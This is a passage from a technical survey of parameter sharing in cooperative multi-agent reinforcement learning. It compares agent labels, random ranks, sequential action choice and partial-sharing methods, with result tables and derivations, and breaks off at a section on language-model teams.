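| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 84.4% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 96.9% | 86.5% | 78.4% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3% | 79.9% | 11.4% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 100% | 92.6% | 82.2% |
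| 10 of three types against 12 (MMM2) | 90.6% | 92.3% | 13.0% |

Labels raised the win rate on every map except the last. With six hydralisks, the unlabelled policy already did far better than separate policies, so most of the advantage came from pooling. With five marines, the unlabelled policy did worse than separate policies, while the labelled one did better. The five marines have nearly the same abilities, so the label probably helps them choose different roles.

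In short scenarios from Google Research Football, by contrast, separate policies won 92.4% of easy counter-attacks, against 79.5% for a shared policy with labels. They also led by about 10 and 12 percentage points in two passing and shooting drills, but trailed by 6 at corner kicks. A labelled network can in principle represent whatever the separate policies learned, so where it did worse, training failed to find policies that the network could represent. Fu and colleagues recommend always giving the policy some information about which agent it is controlling, and trying separate policies when there are few agents.

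Labels can also change how learning depends on the environment. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained a shared $Q$-network on grids where all agents had to reach a single goal. With labels, agents coordinated well on small, sparsely filled grids, unreliably under intermediate conditions, and hardly at all on crowded grids. Without labels, the first two patterns disappeared and success no longer depended on crowding. Yamaguchi's explanation is that removing labels stops each agent's environment from drifting as the others learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because an unlabelled shared policy also changes during training, and every agent's teammates change with it.

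### What labels cost

Labels reduce how much agents learn from one another. A common format is the one-hot label, a list of twenty inputs in which robot 4 has a 1 in fourth place and zeros elsewhere. If $o$ is the observation, the first layer of the network computes

$$W o+u_i+b,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the same for every robot and $u_i$ is the column of weights that belongs to label $i$. In a layer with 128 units, robot 4 therefore has 128 weights of its own, and only its own experience changes them. All the other weights learn from the whole fleet, although the updates for different labels can still interfere there. The more the behaviour depends on the label, the less experience carries over. If every label needs completely different behaviour, robot 4 has only its own twentieth of the data to learn from.

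The format of the label also matters. Image observations have no obvious place for a number. Terry and colleagues tested four ways of marking an agent's type, such as adding a checkerboard pattern as an extra image channel or inverting the colours. Only two worked consistently across five games, and those two were similar to each other.

Labels also tie the policy to a fixed team. A network with twenty label inputs has none for a twenty-first robot, and a spare input would have untrained weights. If the policy has learned to send each robot to the station with its own number, station 4 stays empty when robot 4 breaks down. A dispatcher can avoid part of this problem by assigning the labels each morning to the working robots, so that each label stands for a role. Any robot can then replace any other, but a fleet of nineteen still leaves one role unfilled.

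### Random numbers

Robots that each have a random number generator can tell themselves apart without permanent labels, but only if they communicate. In the XOR game, if each robot draws a number and keeps it private, both still play 0 with the same probability and choose independently, so they earn at most 0.5, as they would by tossing coins. A random signal that both robots observe, such as the last digit of a shared clock, has the same limit. For each value of the signal, they still play 0 with equal probability, so the signal can't assign them different actions.

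If each robot draws its own number and announces it, both can follow the rule "play 0 if your number is the larger one, otherwise play 1". They get a reward of 1 whenever the numbers differ. Both robots still use the same policy, but one now has the larger number as an input and the other has the smaller.

The method extends to larger teams by ranking the numbers. Twenty robots can each go to the packing station that matches their rank. If $n$ robots each announce $k$ random bits, all their numbers differ with probability

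$$\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{2^k}\right).$$

For twenty robots, this probability is about 83% with ten bits each and 99.98% with twenty. Without announcements, the best shared policy fills all twenty stations about twice in a hundred million attempts. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, prove that no shared rule with $k$ announced bits per robot can beat the corresponding probability. Their proof assumes that robots with equal numbers always clash. Such robots can sometimes avoid a clash by also tossing private coins, so the true limit is slightly higher.

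Robots that can only pass messages to a neighbour need more time. Itai and Rodeh give a method for a ring of $n$ processors:

1. At first all $n$ processors are active. When $a$ of them are active, each volunteers with probability $1/a$.
2. Every volunteer sends a token around the ring, and every processor counts the tokens that pass.
3. If there is one volunteer, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active. If there are none, the active processors try again.

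In a large ring this takes about 2.44 attempts on average. The processors have to know the size of the ring. As *Leader Election* explains, if each processor in a ring of six happens to draw the same bits as the one three places away, the processors can't distinguish their ring from a ring of three. A robot has the same problem if it doesn't know how many teammates should be announcing numbers, because it can't tell whether it has received the highest one.

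Patil and colleagues also cite *On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2003) as proof that agents without identifiers need shared random bits to coordinate. That paper shows the narrower result that a limited number of random bits lets an algorithm learn to coordinate in some cases where deterministic algorithms can't. The induction proof and the XOR calculation support the need for announced numbers more directly.

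### A network that uses random ranks

Patil and colleagues build the announcement into a neural network. At every time step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. The network applies attention to a list of agents and a list of tasks, such as landmarks to cover. Attention computes how much each item in a list should influence the output. A mask hides from each agent the teammates with lower numbers but leaves all the tasks visible. The agent with the highest number therefore chooses based only on the tasks, while the one with the lowest number also takes all its teammates into account. Because attention works on lists of any length, the same weights can run in teams of different sizes.

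The table gives success rates in the XOR game and in its three-player version, where all three players must choose different actions. Players sampled their actions from the policy. The six baselines include PPO with a shared policy. Dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random, is included to test whether any kind of noise would work.

| Method | 2 players, 2 actions | 3 players, 3 actions | Trained with 2 players and 3 actions, used with 3 players |
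|---|---|---|---|
| Six baselines | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Random ranks | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Mask removed | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Dropout in place of the mask | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

In the last column the method failed completely, while random play would have succeeded 22% of the time. Training with two players requires only two roles, so the lowest-ranked of three players never learns to take the remaining action. That player probably repeats an action that a teammate has already chosen.

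Training also stopped working at about five players with five actions, even when Patil and colleagues added intermediate rewards. At that size, random play succeeds only $5!/5^5\approx3.8\%$ of the time, so the agents rarely get a reward to learn from. Random ranks make a good shared policy possible, but they don't ensure that the learning algorithm will find it.

Results were better in tasks with richer feedback. Patil and colleagues trained the network with four agents, then used it without further training in teams of two to eight. In one task the agents had to cover landmarks, and in the other they had to collect food that reappeared in random places. The method did better across these sizes than the two others that could handle a change in team size. But in food collection, the version without the mask did about equally well. Agents in different places already observe different things,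 so they don't need random numbers to tell them apart.

In the StarCraft test, Patil and colleagues trained a policy with two stalkers and three zealots on each side. Without further training, it won 49.7% of battles with three stalkers and five zealots on each side. It won 0% without the mask or with dropout in its place. The baselines couldn't play the larger battle because their networks have a fixed number of outputs. On the original map, the new method won 83.2% of battles, while every alternative won 100%.

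Patil and colleagues conclude that the ordering makes the transfer possible and that noise alone doesn't. The dropout result rules out one kind of noise, but symmetry breaking may not be the reason for the success. The version without the mask won every battle on the original map, so the units there evidently didn't need random ranks to coordinate. The mask may instead help by varying how many teammates each unit takes into account. With five units, this number ranges from zero to four, and with eight units, five of the eight ranks still fall in that range. Without the mask, every unit goes from considering four teammates to considering seven. Testing a mask that hides random teammates without ranking them would help distinguish the two explanations.

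The paper also suggests that the method tolerates communication failures and delays because it doesn't rely on synchronised global communication. But every agent needs the others' numbers at every step. If two robots miss each other's broadcasts, each may rank itself highest. Drawing new numbers at every step can also reverse two robots' ranks halfway through a manoeuvre. Drawing them once per episode would avoid these reversals, and the numbers would work as temporary labels.

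### Choosing in turn

Robots can also avoid a clash by choosing one after another, with each robot observing the choices made before its own. In the XOR game, the first robot chooses either action and the second chooses the other one. Both can run the same policy, because the second has an extra input. Fu and colleagues write the joint policy for $N$ agents as

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid o_1,\dots,o_N)=\prod_{m=1}^{N}\pi(a_m\mid o_m,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}).$$

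If every agent observes the full state, a policy that chooses the agents' actions in turn can represent any joint policy, including ones that independent agents can't produce. For example, when four agents must each choose a different one of four actions, 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed. A policy that chose in turn learned to use all 24, while separate policies always settled on one of them.

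The benefit becomes clearer if we split the value of a joint action among the agents. Let $Q(a_1,\dots,a_m)$ be the expected return if the first $m$ agents take these actions and the rest follow the current policy. Let $V$ be the expected return if all of them follow it. Agent $m$ adds

$$A_m=Q(a_1,\dots,a_m)-Q(a_1,\dots,a_{m-1}),$$

where the last term is $V$ for the first agent. When we add these contributions, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

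$$A_1+\dots+A_N=Q(a_1,\dots,a_N)-V .$$

If every agent chooses an action with a positive contribution, the team does better than its current policy. Takayama and Fujita (2025), in *AOAD-MAT*, state this as a theorem that holds for any order of agents. In the XOR game, two agents that toss coins have an expected return of $V=0.5$. The first agent's choice adds nothing, because its partner is still tossing a coin. Once the first agent has played 0, the second can raise the expected return to 1 by playing 1. If the second agent can't observe the first choice, it has no reason to prefer either action.

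Choosing in turn also produced tactics that Fu and colleagues didn't find with their other policy-gradient methods. In a StarCraft battle with two marines against one enemy, the marines stood still and attacked alternately. The enemy moves towards whichever marine has just attacked it, so it kept changing direction and died before reaching either of them. Exactly one marine had to attack at each step, much as in the XOR game.

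The multi-agent transformer of Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) is a well-known network of this kind. One part reads all the agents' observations, and another generates their actions one at a time. During training, the network can process the recorded actions in parallel, but in use it must generate each action before starting the next. If one pass through the network takes 10 milliseconds, generating actions for twenty robots takes 200 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues also found that learning was slower than with separate policies, particularly in games with many agents.

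The multi-agent transformer also needs a central controller or equivalent communication. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people often classify it as a method in which agents train together and act alone, even though each action depends on the other agents' observations and choices. The paper also notes that the network has no memory of earlier steps and that its supposed guarantee of steady improvement is unproven.

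Agents that choose their actions in sequence also need an order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a key modelling choice, because early agents influence later ones. Fu and colleagues shuffled the order at every step of training so that the policy wouldn't depend on any particular order. Takayama and Fujita fix only the first agent in advance and train the network to predict which agent should choose next. Their method did better than the original transformer on StarCraft and simulated robot tasks. *PMAT* (2025) computes a score from each agent's observation and draws the order at random, with higher-scoring agents more likely to go early. Agents with identical observations get identical scores, so only the random draw decides which of them goes first.

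Patil and colleagues object that robots without a central controller can't assume an order, because agreeing on who goes first is itself a symmetry-breaking problem. The objection is sound for identical robots that have to organise themselves, but it matters less when a dispatcher controls the fleet. The dispatcher can use any list of robots as the order, and a robot's place in the list then works like a label. Robots can also set the order by announcing random numbers. In the XOR game they wouldn't need to take turns after that, but turns remain useful when one robot's best choice depends on what another has chosen. If the first robot picks a nearby station because its battery is low, the others can't tell from its rank which station it picked.

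### Remembering an earlier difference

In a repeated XOR game, two robots can settle on different actions without labels, announcements or turns. Each robot tosses a coin to choose its action until the two actions differ, and then repeats that action. The robots don't have to observe each other, because the team earns a reward only when their actions differ. Each robot only has to remember its last action and whether the team earned a reward.

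The robots fail in round $t$ only if their coins have matched in every round so far, which has probability $2^{-t}$. Over $T$ rounds, they therefore expect to lose

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}2^{-t}=1-2^{-T},$$

which is always less than 1. In ten rounds they earn about 9 out of 10, compared with 5 for a shared policy without memory and 10 for a policy with labels that has learned the task.

The choice after a failure has to be random. If the program always takes the most probable action, the two robots fail in every round, which follows from the induction proof. If each robot instead repeats its action with probability $r$ after a failure, they choose different actions in the next round with probability $2r(1-r)$, which is highest at $r=0.5$. After a success, if each repeats its action with probability $s$, their actions stay different with probability $s^2+(1-s)^2$. This equals 1 if they always repeat,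 or if they always switch and so trade roles every round. Remembering their last actions is therefore enough to preserve the difference.

The state of the environment can sometimes record the agents' roles, so the policy doesn't need memory to keep track of them. In the Bridge game, once one agent has stepped aside, the two agents are in different places, and a policy that observes their positions can use them to determine which agent should cross.

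A similar rule can assign twenty robots to twenty packing stations. Each robot picks a free station at random, stays if it is alone there, and otherwise picks again from the stations that no robot has secured. On average, 7.5 robots secure a station in the first round, and about 1.6 are still searching after five rounds. The robots must be able to observe which stations are taken, and clashes must do little harm. If two robots would damage their loads by entering a junction together, they need a label, an announcement or a fixed order before they move, because otherwise they would learn of the conflict only after the damage was done.

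## Agents with different abilities or goals

In the previous examples, any robot could have taken any role. Suppose instead that ten of the twenty robots carry shelves, while the other ten have an arm and pick single items off the shelves. With a label or type as input, one network can in principle represent good behaviour for both kinds. But it is hard to train, because an update that improves the carriers can make the pickers worse, an effect called interference.

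### How much interference costs

Take two agents that share two weights. Each agent's gradient is the direction that raises its own return fastest, and a small step changes its return by about the dot product of the step and the gradient. Suppose the gradients are

$$g_1=(1,0),\qquad g_2=(-0.8,\,0.6),$$

both of length 1. With its own weights, each agent would gain 1 per unit of step size by following its own gradient. The pooled update follows the average, $\bar g=(0.1,\,0.3)$, and the gains are

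$$g_1\cdot\bar g=0.1,\qquad g_2\cdot\bar g=-0.08+0.18=0.1 .$$

Each agent loses 90% of its progress because the two gradients have opposite signs for the first weight. Scaling the averaged step up to length 1 raises each agent's gain to only about 0.32.

Here both agents still improve, but that depends on the gradients having equal length. If agent 1's rewards were three times as large, its gradient would be $(3,0)$ and the average would be $(1.1,\,0.3)$. Agent 2 would then lose 0.7 at every such step.

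For $N$ agents with gradients of length 1, where every pair has dot product $c$, each agent gains

$$\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}.$$

If all the gradients point the same way, $c=1$ and sharing does not reduce any agent's gain. If they are at right angles, $c=0$ and each of twenty agents gains 0.05. At $c=-1/19$, or about −0.05, the twenty gradients cancel completely. Slight conflict between pairs of gradients is therefore enough to stop a large team from learning.

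*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured this disagreement in two repeated games. In the Specialisation Game, each of $N$ agents picks one of $N$ actions and earns $1/k$ if $k$ agents picked the same one. The average reward is the fraction of actions that at least one agent picked, as in the example with packing stations. In the Synchronisation Game, agents earn 1 if they all pick the same action and less otherwise. All agents observe the previous joint action. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

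| Agents | Specialisation: separate | Shared, no labels | Shared, labels | Synchronisation: separate | Shared, no labels | Shared, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With sixteen agents in the Specialisation Game, the labelled agents covered only about two of the sixteen actions. Separate policies scored much higher, at 0.64, but sixteen agents that pick at random average the same. In the other game, the separate policies scored 0.07, close to the minimum of 0.0625. They had apparently learned almost nothing, and their advantage in the Specialisation Game came from starting out different.

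The gradients of the labelled agents had negative dot products. When Tessera and colleagues removed the previous joint action from the input and left only the label, the gradients were nearly at right angles, and rewards rose for every team size. They conclude that mixing labels and observations in one network makes interference worse. The result fits that explanation, but labelled agents in this game don't need the previous actions, whereas in most tasks an agent needs its observations.

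### Padding

A network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so agents with different sensors or actions can't share one directly. Suppose a carrier's observation has 30 numbers and a picker's has 50, while carriers have 5 actions and pickers have 9. Padding adds 20 zeros to each carrier's observation. The network has 9 outputs, and the program sets the probability of the 4 extra actions to zero for carriers. Terry and colleagues' proof about labelled policies relies on this step.

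With padding, the twelfth input may be the distance to a shelf for a carrier and the angle of a joint for a picker. The same weights process both numbers, so learning for one kind of robot can interfere with learning for the other. A designer can avoid this by reserving separate positions for each kind, with 80 inputs and 14 outputs in total, but then the network grows with every new kind of robot and most of a carrier's inputs are zeros. A later robot with more sensors than the designer allowed for doesn't fit. Hu and colleagues add that padding becomes difficult when observations mix several formats, such as images and lists of numbers. Zhong and colleagues call it "neither elegant nor general".

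### Sharing within groups

The first systematic test of sharing among unlike agents came from Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*. They used four kinds of task:

- In blind-particle spread, each agent has a colour and must move to the landmark of that colour, but it can't observe its own colour. In a harder version, agents of different colours also have different sensors.
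- In a coloured warehouse, robots of two types have different actions, and each type earns a reward only for delivering shelves of its own colour.
- In level-based foraging, agents have different strengths that none of them can observe.
- In the StarCraft battle MMM2, the team has seven marines, two marauders and a medical transport, and the reward is common to all.

The table gives the best returns during training, added up over all agents. Higher is better, and "grouped" is their own method.

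| Task | Separate | Shared, no labels | Shared, labels | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, 15 agents, 3 colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
| Spread, 30 agents, 5 colours | −401 | −1,438 | −547 | −372 |
| Same, with different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Spread, 200 agents, 4 colours, different sensors | too costly to run | −6,825 | −4,086 | −2,523 |
| Warehouse, 4 robots | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
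| Warehouse, 8 robots | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.4 | 20.9 |
| Warehouse, 16 robots | 0.3 | 1.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 |
| Foraging, 12 agents | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| StarCraft, 10 units | 72 | 129 | 168 | 179 |

The worst scores in the spreading tasks come from missing information rather than interference. An unlabelled shared policy's input doesn't identify the colour of the agent it is controlling, so it moves the agent to a compromise position between the landmarks. A labelled policy has the information it needs but still scores lower than separate policies. Labelled sharing scored much worse when the agents had different sensors, while separate policies scored about −400 whether or not the sensors differed.

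The ranking reversed in the warehouse, where rewards are rare. With eight or sixteen robots, separate learners hardly ever delivered a shelf. Labelled sharing pooled the few successes and did far better, although its results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation with sixteen robots was 15).

Christianos and colleagues tested whether labelled networks fail because they are too small to hold several behaviours. In spreading tasks with ten agents and one to eight colours, they enlarged the network in proportion to the number of colours, from about 18,000 weights to about 144,000. The larger networks also failed, so the problem was probably in the learning rather than the capacity.

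Their remedy, selective parameter sharing, forms groups of similar agents before the main training begins:

1. All agents act at random for a while. The program records each agent's observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. An encoder, a small network that receives only the agent's label $i$, produces a short list of numbers $z$. In the experiments, the list had five entries.
3. A decoder receives $z$ with the agent's observation $o$ and action $a$, and predicts the reward $r$ and next observation $o'$.
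4. The program trains both networks on the data of all agents to maximise
$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid i)}\big[\log p(r,o'\mid o,a,z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid i)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$
The first term measures how well the decoder predicts. The second keeps the encoder's output $q(z\mid i)$ close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, which discourages needless differences between agents.
5. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar encodings.
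6. Each group trains one shared policy.

The method works because the decoder receives information about the label only through $z$. If red and blue agents earn different rewards for the same move, the decoder can predict those rewards only if $z$ differs between the colours. It does not need $z$ to differ between two red agents, so their encodings end up close together.

The groups matched the real types in every task, including the colours that agents couldn't observe. A standard index for judging clusters also gave the right number of groups. Choosing too many groups did little harm in a warehouse with three colours, but choosing too few lowered returns. With 30 agents, grouping nearly halved the training time compared with separate policies.

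Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that when agents are grouped before training, their random behaviour may not reveal differences that matter later, such as battery size. The method also can't separate identical agents that need different roles. Kim and colleagues found that it did poorly in foraging and in randomised StarCraft battles, which they attribute to its dependence on early data.

### Separate policies that update in turn

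Zhong and colleagues give every agent its own policy, instead of sharing parameters, in a family of methods called heterogeneous-agent reinforcement learning (HARL). They argue that the usual weakness of separate policies comes from updating them all at once. Their methods update one agent at a time, and each update accounts for the earlier ones.

A small game from their paper illustrates the problem. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if the choices differ, 0 if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. Suppose each agent currently plays 0 with probability 0.8, which gives an average reward of 0.6. With this partner, playing 1 earns $0.8\times2-0.2=1.4$ on average, while playing 0 earns only 0.4. But if both agents switch to 1 at the same time, the team gets −1, its lowest reward.

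If agent 1 switches first, to always playing 1, the expected reward rises to 1.4. Agent 2 then does best by always playing 0, and the team earns 2.

Agent 2 doesn't need new data for this, because the program can reweight the recorded games by probability ratios, as SEAC does. Agent 1 used to play 1 only 20% of the time, so each game in which it played 1 now counts five times, and the games in which it played 0 get zero weight. In the reweighted data, agent 2's average reward is $0.2\times5\times2=2$ for playing 0 and −1 for playing 1, which are the correct values.

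The best-known method in the family, HAPPO, applies this reweighting to PPO. It draws a random order of agents and then updates them one by one. When the $m$-th agent's turn comes, the advantage $A$ of a recorded joint action, meaning how much better it was than the old policies' average, gets multiplied by the earlier agents' probability ratios:

$$M_m=\frac{\pi_1^{\text{new}}(a_1)\cdots\pi_{m-1}^{\text{new}}(a_{m-1})}{\pi_1^{\text{old}}(a_1)\cdots\pi_{m-1}^{\text{old}}(a_{m-1})}\;A .$$

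The agent then makes an ordinary PPO update with $M_m$ in place of $A$. Agents that share all their parameters can't use this procedure, because the first agent's update would change every agent's policy.

For an idealised version, Zhong and colleagues prove that no round of updates lowers the team's return and that the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that agents observe the full state and that the program knows the exact advantages. It also requires a penalty on policy changes with the coefficient

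$$C=\frac{4\gamma\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which is 39,600 times the largest advantage when $\gamma=0.99$. Steps under such a penalty would be tiny, so HAPPO uses PPO's limits on policy change instead and gives up the strict guarantee. The multiplied ratios can also become noisy in large teams. If sixteen earlier agents each have a ratio of 1.2, the seventeenth agent's data gets a weight of about 18.

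On tasks where the agents differ, including simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents, football, and pairs of robot hands, the sequential methods generally beat the corresponding simultaneous ones. Their lead grew as the agents became more different. In StarCraft, where the agents are mostly alike, HAPPO's final win rates matched or exceeded those of methods that share weights. But Yu and colleagues found that separate policies did far worse than shared ones on several StarCraft maps. The disadvantage of separate policies therefore seems to depend heavily on how they are trained. Final win rates don't show how much experience each method needed, however.

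### What to share and what to keep private

Partial sharing is meant to pool experience across agents while leaving each one some freedom to behave differently. The methods differ mainly in which part of the network they keep separate for each agent.

Agents can share a network but use different parts of it if each has its own mask, which switches some parts off. An early method, *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), switches off a fixed random set of neurons for each agent. *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) lets the agents learn which individual weights to switch off. Each agent has a threshold for every shared weight and uses the weight only if its size exceeds the threshold. If a shared weight is 0.4 and the thresholds are 0.3 for a carrier and 0.5 for a picker, the carrier uses the weight and the picker replaces it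 with zero.

Kaleidoscope adds a term to the training objective that pushes the agents' masks apart, and it occasionally resets weights that no agent uses. In eleven scenarios, it did better overall than separate policies, full sharing and earlier partial schemes. Without the extra term, masking lowered performance because each agent had a smaller network. Because masked weights are zero, a deployed policy also needed 32% fewer operations than labelled sharing on simulated robots and 11% fewer in StarCraft.

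**Copying neurons with conflicting gradients.** *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that stop learning because the agents' gradients cancel. If four agents' updates to a weight are 1, 1, −1 and −1, they average to zero and the weight doesn't change. GradPS copies the neuron and assigns agents with compatible gradients to the same copy, so the weight changes by 1 in one copy and by −1 in the other. All the agents still share the rest of the network.

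**Private scaling of shared directions.** In Prism, Kim and colleagues write each weight matrix as

$$W_i=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_i)\,V^{\top}.$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ contain patterns that all agents share, and the list $s_i$ sets how strongly agent $i$ uses each pattern. A 256 × 256 matrix has 65,536 weights, but $s_i$ contains only 256 strengths. In the simulated-robot and StarCraft experiments, all agents shared half the strengths, and each agent had its own values for the other half.

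*HPS* gives a reason why this might work. It splits each gradient into a part that changes a weight vector's direction and a part that changes its length, and reports that different agents' gradients largely match in the first part but conflict in the second. For example, if the weight vector is $(1,0)$ and two agents' gradients are $(0.5,0.6)$ and $(-0.5,0.6)$, both gradients turn the vector upwards, but one lengthens it and the other shortens it. Sharing the direction while giving each agent its own length preserves the common part and removes the conflict. The method built on this finding outperformed earlier ones in StarCraft and several other tasks.

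Prism matched or beat the alternatives on most of its tasks, and it remained competitive when Kim and colleagues cut it to half as many weights as separate policies used. But in a task where four agents control the legs of a simulated ant, rewriting the weights in this form produced some of the improvement over labelled sharing even before any agent had private strengths. Part of Prism's advantage may therefore be unrelated to differences between agents.

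**Generated weights.** In HyperMARL, agents share a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each agent has a learned list of numbers $e_i$, called an embedding. The hypernetwork $h_\psi$ turns it into that agent's policy weights, $\theta_i=h_\psi(e_i)$, and only then does the policy receive observations. The gradient with respect to the shared weights $\psi$ is

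$$\nabla_\psi J=\sum_i \nabla_\psi h_\psi(e_i)\;\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i\mid h_i)\big],$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's history. The program first averages each agent's experience into an update for that agent's own policy, then works out how to change the hypernetwork to produce it. Agents can still conflict over $\psi$, but Tessera and colleagues measured less conflict and less noise in the gradient than with labelled sharing.

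In a task where four agents must each collect different food, HyperMARL matched separate policies, while labelled sharing did poorly even when its network had as many weights as the hypernetwork. HyperMARL did worse when its hypernetwork received observations along with the embedding, which supports keeping the two apart. On a simulated humanoid with seventeen agents, HyperMARL did about as well as HAPPO and clearly better than full sharing, so agents that differ don't always need separate weights.

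In StarCraft-like battles with twenty units, where similar behaviour works well, the best version of HyperMARL won 44.6% of battles and the best version of full sharing won 42.1%, a difference well within the margin of error. But with a larger embedding and a wider hypernetwork, HyperMARL's win rate at the same learning rate fell to 11.6%.

Hu and colleagues' method, HetDPS, uses their heterogeneity distance to regroup agents during training. At regular intervals, it measures how differently the environment treats the two agents in each pair, clusters the agents, and matches the new groups to the old ones so that each group inherits a trained policy. In principle, this solves the early-data problem of selective parameter sharing. HetDPS also chooses the number of groups without task-specific settings.

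HetDPS matched or beat the other methods on the tasks tested, including coloured spreading tasks and StarCraft. In the spreading tasks, how often it regrouped the agents made little difference. With 30 agents and five colours, the average reward was −350.2 when it regrouped every 20 updates and −349.1 when it regrouped every 2,000. The agents' colours never change in these tasks, so later regroupings have little to correct. Agents whose abilities change during training would provide a better test of the robustness that Hu and colleagues report.

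### Memory and speed

The number of stored values depends strongly on what is private. The table gives this number, in millions, for one 256 × 256 layer during training. The counts for masks and private scaling come from formulas by Kim and colleagues, with every strength private. The hypernetwork's last hidden layer is assumed to have 64 units.

| Scheme | Private part | 2 agents | 20 agents | 1,000 agents |
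|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | none | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Two groups | one matrix per group | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Separate policies | everything | 0.13 | 1.31 | 65.5 |
| Masks on weights | a threshold per weight | 0.20 | 1.38 | 65.6 |
| Private scaling | 256 values per agent | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Hypernetwork | one embedding per agent | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

Masks on weights need slightly more memory than separate policies, because each agent stores one threshold per weight. A hypernetwork of this size needs more memory than separate policies until there are about 65 agents.

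Training speed differs less. Hu and colleagues found that selective parameter sharing trained at 0.99 times the speed of full sharing, Kaleidoscope at 0.97, separate policies at 0.95, and HetDPS, which has to keep measuring distances, at 0.71.

Returns are harder to compare because most of these papers report them as learning curves from three to ten runs, on different selections of tasks. Each reports its own method at or near the top. The papers also disagree on how the baselines rank. Li and colleagues found that labelled sharing generally outperformed separate policies, except on the four-agent ant. Kim and colleagues, using the same algorithm on similar simulated robots, found that separate policies outperformed full sharing.

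### When specialisation pays

All these methods make it easier for agents to behave differently, but different behaviour doesn't always earn more. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, studied how the answer depends on the reward. In their model, each of $N$ agents divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. Agent $i$ puts effort $r_{ij}$ into task $j$. An inner rule $T$ turns all the efforts on a task into a score, and an outer rule $U$ combines the scores:

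$$R=U\big(T(r_{11},\dots,r_{N1}),\;\dots,\;T(r_{1M},\dots,r_{NM})\big).$$

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward when agents can divide their effort differently, minus the best reward when they must all divide it the same way.

The gain depends on whether $T$ favours unequal or equal effort. Suppose two robots put a total effort of 1 into a task. If the team's score is the larger of their efforts, the team scores 1 when one robot does all the work and 0.5 when they split it equally. If the score is the smaller effort, as when both must hold up a shelf, the team scores 0 when one robot does all the work and 0.5 when they split it equally.

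Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is zero if every inner rule favours equal effort or is indifferent. As in the averaging argument for convex costs, giving every robot the team's average division of effort leaves each task's total unchanged and can't lower any score. If every inner rule strictly favours unequal effort and the team's reward rises with each score, the gain is positive, unless the best uniform plan is always to put all effort into a single task.

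The table applies their formulas to twenty robots and four tasks. In the last column, each robot must choose one task.

| Score for each task | Team reward | Gain, divisible effort | Gain, one task each |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest effort | lowest score | 0.75 | 1 |
| largest effort | average score | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| largest effort | highest score | 0 | 0 |
| average effort | lowest score | 0 | 0.25 |
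| average effort | average score | 0 | 0 |
| smallest effort | any of the three | 0 | 0 |

Specialisation helps most when one robot is enough for each task and the team needs every task done, but it doesn't help when only the best task counts, because all the robots can work on that one.

In this one-step setting, the gain is an upper limit on how much reward a team can lose by sharing a policy. The actual loss can be smaller, because the agents in this model's uniform team all do the same thing, while agents running copies of one policy can act differently. In the earlier example with two sites and a reward that falls with distance from an even split, 100 robots that must all make the same choice earn nothing, so the gain is 1. If the robots instead share a policy that picks each site with equal probability, they earn 0.92.

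Kaleidoscope and Prism both include a term that encourages agents to differ, whether or not the task rewards it. When Kim and colleagues doubled the strength of this term in Prism, the final score improved on the simulated ant, where the legs need different policies, but the effect was weaker in StarCraft. HyperMARL has no such term. Its agents' embeddings stayed about as far apart as at the start of training when the agents had different goals, and the average distance fell by about 12% when they had the same goal.

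To test the theory on tasks with many steps, Amir and colleagues trained agents to reach several goals, play tag and play football under different reward rules. Specialised teams did better than uniform teams under the rules the theory predicted. They also wrote a program that adjusts a simulator's reward rule to widen the gap between specialised and uniform teams, and it found the same kinds of rule. The gap disappeared when they gave the agents richer observations, because agents with identical networks could then take different roles based on what they observed.

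## Language-model agents trained with shared weights

Language-model agents that work as a team can also have shared or separate policies. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights determine the probability of each next token. In a programming team, a planner might outline a solution, a coder write the program and a checker look for mistakes. If all three are trained with reinforcement learning, they can share one model, each have their own, or share in part, such as one model for the planner and checker and another for the coder.

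### The role prompt as a label

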